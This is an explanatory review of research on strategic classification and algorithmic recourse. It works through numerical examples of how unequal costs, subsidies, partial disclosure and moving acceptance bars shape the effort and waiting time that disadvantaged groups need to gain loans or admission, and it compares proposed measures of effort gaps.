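When a rule uses several features, people can also take different routes. Milli and colleagues assumed that two routes to the same likelihood take equal effort, but Hu and colleagues allow for a student who can raise her SAT score but can't change last year's grades. Suppose a university adds up a test mark and an essay mark. A point on the test takes 0.05 units of effort in the advantaged group and 0.10 in the other, while a point on the essay takes 0.08 in both. With one unit of effort, an advantaged student can gain 20 points through the test, and a disadvantaged student can gain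 12.5 points through the essay.

Theorem 1 extends the result to such cases, provided that each feature has a constant cost per unit. No sensible rule, whatever its shape, wrongly rejects advantaged people or wrongly accepts disadvantaged ones. If a rule rejects a qualified advantaged person, the institution could keep it and also accept anyone who passes the test that sorts the advantaged group perfectly. This change would admit that person without admitting anyone unqualified, since disadvantaged people can't raise their features further than advantaged people can. The original rule therefore wasn't the best available.

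### When a subsidy backfires

If unequal costs cause the mistakes, an institution might pay part of the disadvantaged group's costs. In Hu and colleagues' model, the institution chooses the share it pays and the bar for acceptance to minimise its mistakes plus three quarters of its spending. They find that the institution's best choice can leave applicants in both groups worse off and none better off.

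The paper's main example has two groups of equal size with starting scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. The cost functions are $c_a(x) = 8\sqrt{x} + x$ for the advantaged group and $c_d(x) = 12\sqrt{x}$ for the disadvantaged group. People are qualified if they score at least 0.4 in the advantaged group or at least 0.3 in the disadvantaged group. Without a subsidy, the institution sets the bar at 0.398. With a subsidy, it pays 44.2% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the bar to 0.546. The cost functions imply the following efforts.

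| Applicant | Effort with no subsidy, bar 0.398 | Effort with subsidy, bar 0.546 |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, starts at 0.33 | 0.68 | Gives up |
| Disadvantaged, starts at 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Disadvantaged, starts at 0.45 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Advantaged, starts at 0.35 (unqualified) | 0.36 | Gives up |
| Advantaged, starts at 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |

The applicant at 0.35 now has to climb so much further that her own share is more than twice what she paid before. Qualified disadvantaged people who start between 0.3 and 0.348 no longer get in. Only the institution gains, with its total penalty falling from about 0.064 to 0.052 if its spending is averaged over all applicants, as its mistakes are.

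The subsidy does harm in this example because it leads the institution to switch from the low end of the interval to the high end. Without a subsidy, the institution is almost indifferent between them. A bar of 0.398 wrongly accepts 12.8% of the advantaged group, and a bar of 0.546 would wrongly reject 13.0% of the disadvantaged group. The subsidy cuts the second figure to 4.8%, which makes the high bar the better choice. If the institution had already been using the high bar, the same subsidy would have admitted qualified people who start between 0.348 and 0.430 and made the bar easier to reach for everyone else in their group. Whether a subsidy backfires therefore depends heavily on which bar the institution was using before.

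Hu and colleagues reply that the harm is avoidable, because a conscientious institution can offer the subsidy and still classify people as it did before. If the bar stayed at 0.398, the applicant at 0.35 would pay only 0.26. But unqualified disadvantaged people who start between 0.232 and 0.3 could then reach the bar too, so the institution would be paying to make more mistakes and would need a reason other than accuracy to do so. A promise to keep accepting the same disadvantaged people would protect them less than a promise to keep the same bar, because the institution could raise the bar to 0.486 without losing any of them, and the applicant at 0.35 would then pay 0.71 rather than 0.26.

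Subsidies look better when effort brings real improvement. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) models people who decide whether to invest in becoming qualified, which costs the disadvantaged group more. One reason for the higher cost is that low-income families pay interest on loans for college tuition. In this model, a subsidy raises the disadvantaged group's investment at every equilibrium, but at some equilibria the advantaged group invests less than it would without the subsidy.

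When all effort is gaming, everyone may prefer that nobody be able to change their features. Hu and colleagues show this with costs of $3x$ and $4x$ and the same cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.3. If the institution balances its two kinds of mistake, it sets its bar at about 0.64 when people can raise their features and 0.35 when they can't. Preventing people from raising their features increases the average benefit minus effort from 0.53 to 0.65 in the advantaged group and from 0.49 to 0.65 in the disadvantaged group, and the share of people whom the institution misjudges falls from about 9% to 5% in each. An institution could therefore help the disadvantaged group more by relying on features that are hard to game than by subsidizing that group's gaming.

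### Learning the rule from other people

In all these examples, applicants know the rule. In practice, lenders keep their scoring models private, and people infer what counts from friends who have applied. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models two groups that learn this way.

The institution scores people with a weighted sum of their features, using weights $w$. Members of each group infer the weights from their peers' features and scores, so they can learn only about features that vary among those peers. If everyone a woman knows rents her home, for example, she can't learn from them how owning a home would change her score. The model assumes that people put no effort into changes whose effect they can't see. Group $g$ therefore behaves as if the weights were $\Pi_g w$, the projection of $w$ onto the directions in which its members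 differ.

Suppose that changing the features by a vector $z$ takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ units of effort in both groups. The least effort that raises a score by $s$ is then $s^2 / (2\lVert w \rVert^2)$ for someone who knows the whole rule and $s^2 / (2\lVert \Pi_g w \rVert^2)$ for someone who knows only her group's part of it. If the rule gives equal weight to three features and a group can see only two of them, its members need 50% more effort for the same gain. Required effort, as defined earlier, is still the same for everyone here, because the change that takes the least effort exists whether or not people know about it. When people choose how much effort to exert, the less informed exert a third less than fully informed people would, because they see less reward for it.

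Bechavod and colleagues consider a benevolent institution that chooses its weights to maximise the total improvement in people's true quality. It shifts weight towards features that both groups understand. In one example, the true importance of three features is in the proportions 2, 2 and 1. The first group can see features one and three, and the second can see two and three. Equal weights produce more total improvement than the true weights, because both groups respond to the third feature.

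Even this institution can make one group worse. In another example, true quality depends only on the second of two features, and one group can see only the weight on the first. The institution gives the first feature a negative weight because this helps to steer the other group. The less informed group responds by lowering its first feature, and since its costs tie the two features together, its second feature and therefore its quality fall too. The other group gains about thirteen times as much quality as this group loses. In this model, neither group can get worse if their costs are proportional to each other, however little their knowledge overlaps, but ignorance alone can still leave one group with less improvement than the other.

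When the two groups have identical costs, their improvement differs by at most $\lVert \Pi_1 w^* - \Pi_2 w^* \rVert$, where $w^*$ holds the true weights. This bound measures how differently the groups see those weights. Bechavod and colleagues computed the difference and the bound for Taiwanese credit records and for *Adult*, a standard dataset of personal characteristics. In the credit data, the bound was about 0.5 for both age and education groups, but the difference in improvement was 0.34 between people aged up to 25 and older people and only 0.05 between education groups. In *Adult*, the difference reached 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else.

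These numbers rest on assumptions, not evidence, about what people knew. Bechavod and colleagues assumed that people of similar age, education, country or marital status learn from each other, and that each group understands the five directions in which its own features vary most. They also assumed the costs. The experiments show how large the differences could be if people learned this way. The contrast in the credit data shows that a low overlap in knowledge needn't lead to a large difference in results.

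### When more disclosure widens the gap

An institution can also decide how much of its rule to reveal. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies an institution that shows everyone its true weights $\theta$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\nu$. When $\nu = 0$, people see the exact rule. Benefits are proportional to scores, so there is no threshold to reach and nobody has a reason to give up entirely.

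In the simplest version, changing feature $i$ by $z$ takes $\tfrac{1}{2}k_i z^2$ units of effort, and each $k_i$ is higher in the disadvantaged group. Let $r_i = 1/k_{a,i} - 1/k_{d,i}$, which measures how much more the advantaged group responds to the same incentive. Naive people, who take the blurred weights at face value, produce these average gaps in score gains and in utility, meaning score gain minus effort:

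$$G_{\text{score}} = \sum_i \theta_i^2\, r_i, \qquad G_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\theta_i^2 - \nu^2\right) r_i.$$

The noise doesn't affect the score gap, because the errors cancel out on average. But every misguided change takes effort, and the advantaged group makes larger ones. The table uses the values from an example by Avasarala and colleagues, in which the true weights are 1 and 0.5, and $k$ is 2 and 1 in the advantaged group and 4 and 3 in the other.

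| Noise | Score gap | Effort, advantaged | Effort, disadvantaged | Utility, advantaged | Utility, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.417 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| 0.67 | 0.417 | 0.716 | 0.299 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 1.125 | 0.458 | −0.375 | −0.125 |

Avasarala and colleagues point out that an institution concerned only with equal utility would choose the middle row, but that both groups do best under full disclosure. In the middle row, the disadvantaged group loses four fifths of its utility, and the gap closes only because the advantaged group loses even more. With still more noise, the gap grows without limit in the disadvantaged group's favour while both groups lose utility. I don't think an institution could defend this as help for the disadvantaged group.

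The other kind of person in the study is Bayesian, which means that she starts with a belief about the weights and adjusts it according to how reliable the new information is. If her initial uncertainty has standard deviation $\gamma$, she gives the signal a weight of $b = \gamma^2/(\gamma^2 + \nu^2)$ and her initial belief $\theta_0$ the rest. She largely ignores a very noisy signal, so the gaps can't grow without limit. When both groups start with the same belief, the score gap is

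$$G_{\text{score}} = (1 - b)\sum_i \theta_{0,i}\,\theta_i\, r_i + b \sum_i \theta_i^2\, r_i.$$

More disclosure moves the gap steadily from the first sum towards the second. If people start out thinking that nothing they do matters, nobody makes any effort and the gap starts at zero. In the example above, it then rises to 0.417 as they learn the truth, because the advantaged group can act on it more easily. If people initially believe that every weight is twice its real size, disclosure halves the gap from 0.833 to 0.417. Avasarala and colleagues consider such overestimates less common, so when both groups begin with the same beliefs, they expect disclosure to widen the score gap more often than narrow it.

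The utility gap changes less regularly with disclosure. It grows steadily if people are confident in a belief that is far from the truth. If they are uncertain enough, the gap is smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure, where the signal is reliable enough to act on but still causes many misguided changes. In the same example, if the initial belief happens to be right and $\gamma = 1$, the utility gap is 0.208 with full disclosure or none, and 0.094 when the noise is also 1. Again, neither group benefits from the smaller gap, and the disadvantaged group's utility falls from 0.167 to 0.094.

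The case for disclosure is stronger if the disadvantaged group also knows less at the start. Avasarala and colleagues combine their model with that of Bechavod and colleagues. In the combined model, each group starts with correct beliefs about some features and no beliefs about the rest. The example above then has the following score gaps.

| What people know beforehand | Score gap with no disclosure | Score gap with full disclosure |
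|---|---|---|
| Both groups know only the first weight | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| Advantaged group knows everything, disadvantaged group nothing | 0.750 | 0.417 |
| Disadvantaged group knows everything, advantaged group nothing | −0.333 | 0.417 |

Full disclosure always leaves the same gap, the one caused by unequal costs. Whether this is an improvement depends on what each group knew before. Avasarala and colleagues prove that disclosure can narrow the score gap for every possible set of weights only if the advantaged group already knows everything the disadvantaged group knows. The first row shows that this condition isn't sufficient, since groups with equal knowledge also meet it. If costs are equal and only knowledge differs, full disclosure eliminates both gaps.

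An institution may have its own reasons to reveal or conceal its rule. Bechavod and colleagues show that when everyone knows the full rule, the most accurate weights make no group worse, which they offer as a reason for a bank to be more open. But in their model, people who change their features really improve. In *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025), Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues let rejected applicants either follow the institution's advice, which makes them more creditworthy, or falsely report the features of someone who qualified. Every piece of advice describes a profile that only just qualifies, which others can copy once applicants share it. A bank that gains from each repaid loan and loses from each default will therefore often withhold advice from most or all rejected applicants. The average cost of getting a positive decision then rises, often most for disadvantaged groups.

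Copying may also be easier under some rules than others. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) considers rules that treat similar people similarly, which let an applicant use accepted peers as a guide. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) examines an institution's choice to hide the fairness constraints it applies.

Chen and colleagues find that when a government or another third party subsidizes real improvement, more applicants can come to prefer it to copying, and the bank can become more willing to advise them. In their simulations and theory, this lowers the cost of qualifying and reduces the unfairness between groups. But their bank has a fixed decision rule, so it can't respond to the subsidy by raising its standard, as the institution in the example by Hu and colleagues did.

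## How is an effort gap measured?

Researchers measure effort gaps in several ways, which can give different answers about which group is worse off, even for the same people and the same acceptance threshold. The social gap of Milli and colleagues fixes the threshold and compares the average effort that qualified people in each group need to reach it. Other measures fix the effort and compare how much people gain from it, average over everyone, or include only people who were rejected.

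An invented example shows how the measures differ. A lender requires a score of 60 and has ten applicants from each group. The advantaged applicants score 45, 50, 55, 60, 62, 65, 70, 75, 80 and 85. The disadvantaged applicants score 35, 40, 45, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 62. If anyone scoring 60 or more counts as zero, the average distance to the required score is 3 points in the advantaged group and 10.2 in the disadvantaged group.

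### Effort as a rise in rank

*On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019) proposed three measures for models that predict a number, such as a student's grade. In the simplest version, the reward $R(x, x')$ for changing features from $x$ to $x'$ is the rise in the prediction. $E_s(x, x')$ is the effort a member of group $s$ needs to make that change. Each measure compares an average across groups.

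- Bounded effort is the largest reward a person can get with a fixed amount of effort: $\max_{x'} R(x, x')$ subject to $E_s(x, x') \le \delta$.
- Threshold reward is the least effort that brings a fixed reward: $\min_{x'} E_s(x, x')$ subject to $R(x, x') \ge \delta$.
- Effort-reward is the best available balance of the two: $\max_{x'} \left[R(x, x') - E_s(x, x')\right]$.

In practice, $x'$ ranges only over people in the dataset, as if everyone chose a role model to imitate.

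The effort function is the unusual part. Let $Q_{s,k}(v)$ be the share of group $s$ whose value of feature $k$ is $v$ or lower. For numerical features where higher is better, effort is the rise in a person's rank within their own group, averaged over the $K$ features:

$$E_s(x, x') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\; Q_{s,k}(x'_k) - Q_{s,k}(x_k)\}.$$

The full formula can also add a constant for making any change and weight features differently, though the paper sets every weight to 1. The idea behind the measure comes from the economics of equality of opportunity. If few members of a group have reached a high value on a feature, Heidari and colleagues take this as a sign that the group's circumstances make that value hard to reach.

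In the lender's example, a disadvantaged applicant who raises her score from 45 to 60 overtakes six of the ten people in her group, so her effort is 0.6. An advantaged applicant who makes the same gain overtakes two people in his group and draws level with a third, so his effort is 0.3. With effort limited to 0.3, he could gain 15 points, but she could gain only 7, by imitating the person who scored 52. This effort function therefore combines the two sources of disadvantage, because a group with lower starting scores also needs more effort for each point.

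The formula works less well for people at the top of their group. Suppose the disadvantaged applicant at 62 wants to reach 80. Nobody in her group scores above her, so she has nobody to overtake and her effort is zero. An advantaged applicant would need 0.4 for the same increase. Heidari and colleagues want a value that very few people in a group have achieved to count as very difficult. Their formula does this for people who start low, but it assigns no effort to someone who already has the group's highest score and raises it further.

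They tested the measures on records of 649 students at two Portuguese secondary schools, using three models that predict a final grade out of 20. Under threshold reward, the same linear model looked unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair, depending on the reward chosen. Under bounded effort, the ranking of the three models also changed with the amount of effort allowed. These results are consistent because gaining one grade point and gaining five are different tasks and can be hard for different people. But an auditor who sees the data before choosing $\delta$ can select a value that gives the verdict they want.

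Threshold reward fixes the size of a person's gain but not their final outcome. A two-point gain takes one student from a grade of 8 to 10 and another from 15 to 17, so groups that need equal effort by this measure may still need very different effort to reach the same grade.

Effort-reward doesn't require choosing a $\delta$, but it subtracts ranks from grade points. The rise in rank, averaged over numerical features, can't exceed 1, while predicted grades can differ by many points, so the reward will usually dominate. Anyone who uses the measure has to decide how many grade points a given rise in rank is worth.

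The effort-reward gap can reveal differences between groups that error rates miss. Heidari and colleagues compared two models of the student data with average errors of 2.03 and 2.05 grade points and similar errors for men and women. Their effort-reward gaps were 0.043 and 0.532. The model with the larger gap also used features that students can't change, such as their parents' education, and gave study time about a quarter of the weight that the other model did, so an extra unit of study time brought students a smaller reward. But this model was also fitted with a much stronger penalty on large weights (200 instead of 0.1), so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the unchangeable features. The smaller reward for study time also doesn't explain why men and women fared differently, since it applied to both.

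### Distance to the bar among the rejected

People who have just been turned down have the most obvious interest in what it would take to get a different answer. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, start with them. For a person with features $x$ whom the classifier $h$ rejects, they define recourse as the distance to the nearest accepted features:

$$r(x) = \min_{h(x') = 1} d(x, x').$$

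One measure of the effort gap uses a distance $d$ as the cost of the changes a person must make to get the positive outcome. It averages this required effort over the rejected members of each group and takes the difference between the averages.

In the lender's example, the average is 11.3 points for the nine rejected disadvantaged applicants and 10 for the three rejected advantaged ones. The gap is 1.3 points, compared with 7.2 when the average includes all applicants. Most of the disadvantage comes from how many people the bar excludes, which an average over rejected applicants doesn't measure.

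The measured gap can even grow when disadvantaged applicants do better. Suppose the disadvantaged applicants at 54, 56 and 58 all reach 60 and get their loans. Those still rejected were the furthest from the bar, so the average distance among rejected applicants in the group rises to 15 points and the gap grows from 1.3 to 5. Yet nobody has moved further from the bar, and the average distance over the whole group has fallen from 10.2 to 9.

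Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to keep this gap small on three credit datasets and one dataset of criminal defendants. With support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, the gap fell by 51% to 100% on the training data but by only 0% to 55% on new people. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. On the German credit data, the linear version cut the gap by 80% in training but not at all in testing. That test set had only about 200 people, and only some of them were rejected, so a few individuals could easily change the average.

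The paper opens with a fair complaint that some advice is infeasible. A bank might tell one applicant to double her net worth but tell someone from another group to take a cheap course in money management. However, the paper's measure of effort doesn't specify which changes a person can make. The formulas allow some features to be harder to change than others, but the experiments set this difficulty to 1 for every feature. A short distance therefore counts as little effort even if it requires a change that nobody can make.

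A year earlier, in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), Ustun, Spangher and Liu had compared more closely matched people, men and women with the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. The effort needed to get a loan could still differ between them, even when the model ignored gender. People with similar predicted risk have scores about equally far from the approval threshold, so any remaining difference should come from which features they would have to change and by how much. This comparison helps find unequal effort, but it removes much of the gap that comes from one group starting with lower scores.

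### The share of rejected people within reach

Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, fix the effort again but count people instead of averaging distances. Suppose a classifier gives each person a score $f(x)$ and accepts those at 0.5 or above. Let $m_\delta(x)$ be the highest score that a person with features $x$ can reach through changes no larger than an effort budget $\delta$. The classifier satisfies equal improvability if this probability is the same in every group $g$:

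$$P\left(m_\delta(x) \ge 0.5 \mid \text{rejected},\ g\right).$$

The probability is the share of a group's rejected people who could get accepted within the budget. Only changes to "improvable" features, such as salary or exam grades, count. The measure excludes immutable features, such as age, and features that people can change without becoming better qualified. It therefore leaves out gaming, which most models of strategic classification focus on.

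The result depends on the effort budget as much as it did for Heidari and colleagues. With 4 points of effort, two of the nine rejected disadvantaged applicants in the lender's example could reach the bar, and none of the three rejected advantaged applicants could. With 10 points, 56% of the disadvantaged applicants and 67% of the advantaged ones could reach it, so the disadvantaged group is now worse off. With 12 points, both shares are two thirds and the rule counts as fair.

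Guldogan and colleagues argue that their measure is less sensitive to outliers than an average distance. Adding one rejected person at distance $M$ to a dataset of $n$ people can raise the average gap by about $M/n$, but can change the gap in shares by at most about $1/n$. If the applicant who scored 35 had scored 0, the average distance among rejected disadvantaged applicants would have risen from 11.3 to 15.2 points, while the share within 10 points of the bar would have stayed the same.

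This robustness is a drawback when an extreme value reflects a person who is very far from the bar rather than a data error. With a budget of 10 points, equal improvability treats an applicant who is 11 points short exactly like one who is 60 points short. An institution could satisfy it while the people furthest from the bar in one group kept falling further behind.

The paper also translates bounded effort into the language of acceptance and rejection, by counting the people who are currently rejected and could get in within the budget as a share of their whole group. This share is the product of two others:

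$$P(\text{rejected and within reach}) = P(\text{rejected}) \times P(\text{within reach} \mid \text{rejected}).$$

With a budget of 10 points, it is 50% for the disadvantaged applicants and 20% for the advantaged ones. The disadvantaged group appears to do better because more of its members were rejected in the first place. The same identity explains a theorem in the paper. Under mild conditions, a rule that satisfies any two of demographic parity, equal improvability and this version of bounded effort also satisfies the third.

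*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey by Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), gives this version as the definition of bounded effort. The definition uses one measure of distance for everyone, so the same change takes the same effort in both groups. This leaves out an important part of the original measure, which Heidari and colleagues built around the possibility that the effort differs between groups.

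Training a classifier for equal improvability seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Guldogan and colleagues tested this on census data for 195,665 people in California, treating education as the only improvable feature and allowing it to rise by up to three levels. For each sex, they compared the share of rejected people who could gain acceptance this way with the share among all rejected people. Training for equal improvability reduced the larger of the two gaps from 3.1 percentage points to 0.6, while the error rate rose from 18.4% to 19.3%.

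They also report simulations in which equal improvability brought two groups' features together faster than other fairness rules did. The simulations oddly assume that a rejected person at distance $u$ from the bar improves by $1/(u + 0.25)^2$, so someone one unit short gains 0.64, but someone barely short gains almost 16. The starting standard deviations were between 0.5 and 2, so a person who needed almost no improvement would end up far above everyone else. It is plausible that people try harder when success is close, but these results are weak evidence of what real applicants would do.

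### When changing one feature moves others

A distance measure treats features as independent, but they often change together. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rise in income, which will probably also increase a person's savings.

Suppose a lender adds up an income score and a savings score, and an applicant is 6 points short. Raising either score by one point takes one unit of effort. Measured by distance, she needs 6 units of effort in either group. But suppose each extra point of income also brings half a point of savings in the advantaged group and only a fifth of a point in the disadvantaged group, where more of each pay rise goes towards old debts. Raising income alone then takes 4 units in the advantaged group and 5 in the disadvantaged group. Distance shows no gap because it ignores the savings that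 follow from higher income.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues capture such effects with a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each feature from its direct causes and an unobserved term specific to the person. Calculating one person's cost of recourse takes four steps.

1. Use her current features to infer her personal terms.
2. Choose some features to change, and replace their equations with the new values.
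3. Recompute every feature that depends on them, keeping the personal terms fixed.
4. Among all changes that lead to acceptance, find the one with the lowest cost, counting only what she changed deliberately.

The group measure averages this cost over the rejected members of each group. A stricter, individual measure compares a person's cost with what it would have been if she had belonged to the other group with the same personal terms. Groups with equal averages can still fail the stricter test. In the paper's most extreme example, half of each group is accepted and the average costs are equal, yet every person would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group. However, the individual measure is the largest difference for any person, so a single unusual person can determine the result.

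Fair predictions can hide an effort gap even without causal links. In another example, a bank gives credit cards to people whose income is above a certain level, a rule that perfectly predicts who should get one. Incomes in both groups are centred on that level, but their standard deviation is twice as large in one group. The bank rejects half of each group, but rejected people fall short by an average of about 1.6 in the more varied group and 0.8 in the other.

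In simulations with three features, von Kügelgen and colleagues found no clear relationship between the distance gap and the causal gap. On one dataset with linear causal links between the features, an ordinary logistic regression had a distance gap of 0.63 and a causal gap of 0.53. A version that used only the parts of the features that group membership doesn't influence had a smaller distance gap (0.35) but a larger causal gap (0.77). On data without causal links between the features, switching to that version also lowered the distance gap, from 0.48 to 0.43, and raised the causal gap, from 0.50 to 0.90. Causal links between features therefore can't fully explain why the two measures disagree.

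The greater problem is that nobody knows the true equations for real applicants. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, explain that data can't always determine them, even with a correct causal diagram. Two models can share the same diagram and fit the same data but make different predictions about what would have happened to a person, and the individual measure depends entirely on these predictions.

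### One feature and the chance of success

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Equality of Effort*, ask a narrower causal question: how far would a woman have to raise her credit score before her chance of a loan reached, say, 80%, and would a similar man need to go as far? They use the framework of potential outcomes, where $Y(t)$ is the result a person would get if one chosen feature, the treatment, had the value $t$. For each group $g$, they find the lowest value that brings the average chance of success up to a target $\gamma$:

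$$\Psi_g(\gamma) = \min\{t : E[Y_g(t)] \ge \gamma\}.$$

The effort gap is the difference between the groups' values of $\Psi$. Comparing whole groups detects disadvantage when the same qualification gives one group a lower chance of success. It doesn't measure how far each group must improve from its current level, because $\Psi$ is a level to be reached. For an individual, the paper compares men and women who share her current level and other characteristics, so their starting points are equal.

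The test used the *Adult* dataset, with education on a scale from 0 to 4 as the treatment and a high income as the outcome. A structural causal model estimated that men had a 74% chance of a high income at level 3, while women had a 47% chance at level 3 and a 71% chance at level 4. To reach a target of 70%, men therefore needed level 3, which covers some college and associate degrees, and women needed level 4, which covers bachelor's degrees through doctorates.

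Huang and colleagues' three estimation methods give inconsistent results at this target, although the researchers describe them as generally consistent. When they reweighted the data to make people with different levels of education comparable, they estimated women's chance at level 4 at only 49%. On that estimate, no amount of education would bring women to the target, so the measure gives no number for the gap. A regression put the same chance at 81%. The estimates from all three methods were lower for women than for men at every level, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size.

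The definition allows only one treatment variable, so it can't represent an applicant who combines a course with longer working hours, or who chooses whichever of the two is easier. The estimates also assume that no hidden factor affects both education and income. Makhlouf and colleagues note that the potential outcomes framework typically also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This assumption fails wherever people compete for a fixed number of places, because a degree is worth less to each applicant if all the others get one too.

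### What no measure observes

The table compares these measures with the social gap and with time-to-recourse, the average number of rounds rejected people wait before being accepted.

| Measure | Whose effort it covers | Unit of effort | Causal knowledge needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social gap | Qualified people | Assumed cost of reaching the bar | None | Depends on who counts as qualified |
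| Bounded effort, threshold reward | Everyone | Rise in rank within the group | None | Verdict can change with the chosen level |
| Effort-reward | Everyone | Rise in rank within the group | None | Subtracts ranks from rewards in other units |
| Average distance to the bar | Rejected people | Distance between features | None | Sensitive to outliers and blind to how many are rejected |
| Equal improvability | Rejected people, as a share within reach | Size of change in improvable features | Which features reflect real quality | Verdict can change with the budget; ignores distance beyond it |
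| Causal recourse | Rejected people, or one person in two groups | Size of deliberate changes | A full causal model | Data may not determine the answer |
| Equality of effort | Everyone, or matched individuals | Level of one feature | No hidden common causes | Can't combine several kinds of effort |
| Time-to-recourse | Rejected people who later succeed | Rounds of waiting | None | Leaves out people who never succeed |

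None of the effort measures uses data on the money, hours or strain a change actually required. Huang and colleagues say they leave out the money and other resources a change takes because datasets often don't include them. Guldogan and colleagues suggest weighting harder features more heavily, so that publishing a paper counts as more effort than raising a grade average, but someone still has to supply those weights. Their California experiment counts a level of education as the same effort for men and women.

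Heidari and colleagues come closest to estimating difficulty from data, since their ranks show how common each value is within a group. But a value can be rare because it is hard to reach or because few people want it. If women at a school rarely join a club they find dull, the ranks will make joining look difficult for them.

The size of an effort gap can depend heavily on the units, as an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues shows. They compared hypothetical versions of a person in *Adult* whom their model predicted to have a low income. As a young man from the United States, he could change the prediction by completing professional school, which counted as 6.2 units of effort. As a young man from elsewhere, he would have to become self-employed and work 92 hours a week, which counted as 64.2. This version of him now works 27.8 hours, and the increase to 92 is almost exactly 64.2, so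 each extra weekly hour counts as one unit. If the researchers had measured working time in blocks of ten hours, the extra work would have counted as about 6.4 units, nearly the same as the professional degree.

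## How much longer does the disadvantaged group wait?

An applicant's distance from the bar determines how much she has to do, but not how long she takes to do it. Until she reaches the bar, she goes without the loan or the university place, and the bar may move in that time. Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, measured effort and waiting time in a simulation of people who keep reapplying for a limited number of places. When the gap between the two groups was large at the start, successful reapplicants from the disadvantaged group made 1.64 times as much effort as those from the advantaged group and waited 1.57 rounds longer.

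### A bar that moves while people climb

Suppose an applicant is $d$ points below the bar and gains $s$ points per round, while the bar rises by $r$ points per round. The gap shrinks by $s - r$ points each round, so she waits $d/(s - r)$ rounds. The table compares two applicants who each gain 2 points per round.

| Rise of the bar per round | Wait from 3 points below | Wait from 6 points below | Difference |
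|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The two applicants start 3 points apart in every row, but the difference in their waiting times doubles when the bar rises by 1 point per round. Their total effort also doubles, because they keep gaining 2 points per round for twice as long. If the bar rose by 2 points per round, neither would ever reach it. A rising bar lengthens the wait even more when each step takes more effort. If the second applicant could gain only 1.5 points per round, she would wait 4 rounds with a fixed bar and 12 with a bar that rises by 1 point per round.

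The bar can rise like this when places are scarce. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell et al., 2023) describes a loan applicant whose credit score is 50 points too low. She may need six months to a year to gain the points, and by then other rejected applicants have improved and new ones have arrived. If the lender has a fixed number of loans, the bar is the lowest score that gets one. It stays the same only if the number of people who now reach it equals the number of loans.

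Fonseca and colleagues define recourse reliability as the share of people who get a place, out of those who have improved enough to reach the previous round's bar. They simulated 100 initial applicants, with 10 places and 8 to 12 newcomers in each of 50 rounds, and found few settings in which advice stayed reliable. If the bar falls, people who followed the earlier advice have done more than they needed to. Even a nearly constant bar didn't guarantee a place, since many people ended up tied at the bar when they followed the advice exactly. When about half of them acted each round and newcomers alone nearly filled the places, reliability fell close to zero.

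Advice can fail even faster if people accepted earlier have to compete again. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026), the institution accepts a fixed share of the whole population, and the people it accepted before keep their scores and stay in the running. A rejected person who climbs exactly to the old bar therefore competes with enough people at or above that score to fill every place. In experiments on real and synthetic data, people who aimed at the old bar had hardly any better chance of acceptance than people who did nothing, although the scoring model never changed. Aiming higher helped, but it took more effort.

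Recommended changes can also stop working over time, even when applicants don't compete with each other. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that a degree takes years and paying down debt can take months, while inflation and interest rates keep changing. They kept the decision rule fixed and let people's features follow a trend. The stronger the trend, the more often the recommended changes failed to bring acceptance later. The same action can also help less if someone takes it later. For example, a degree earned late in a career can add little to a salary.

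Institutions also retrain their models, which De Toni and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The longer an applicant waits, the more likely she is to face any of these changes. If an institution has a 10% chance of replacing its rule in each round, an applicant who needs three rounds has a 27% chance of facing a new rule before she finishes, and one who needs six rounds has a 47% chance.

### Effort and time per success

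Bell and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pupils who apply to a school's gifted programme. Anne starts just below the cut-off and gets in on her second attempt. Dawn starts much lower, improves a lot each time, and still has no place after reapplying three times.

Let $R_g$ be the members of group $g$ who received a rejection and later got a place. Effort-to-recourse and time-to-recourse are averages over these people:

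$$\text{ETR}(g) = \frac{1}{|R_g|}\sum_{x \in R_g} \sum_i c(x_i, x_{i+1}), \qquad \text{TTR}(g) = \frac{1}{|R_g|}\sum_{x \in R_g} \delta(x).$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's features in round $i$, so the inner sum adds up her effort over all her attempts. The number of rounds between her first rejection and her acceptance is $\delta(x)$. Bell and colleagues divide the disadvantaged group's effort by the advantaged group's and regard ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 as tolerable. They compare waiting times as a difference in rounds.

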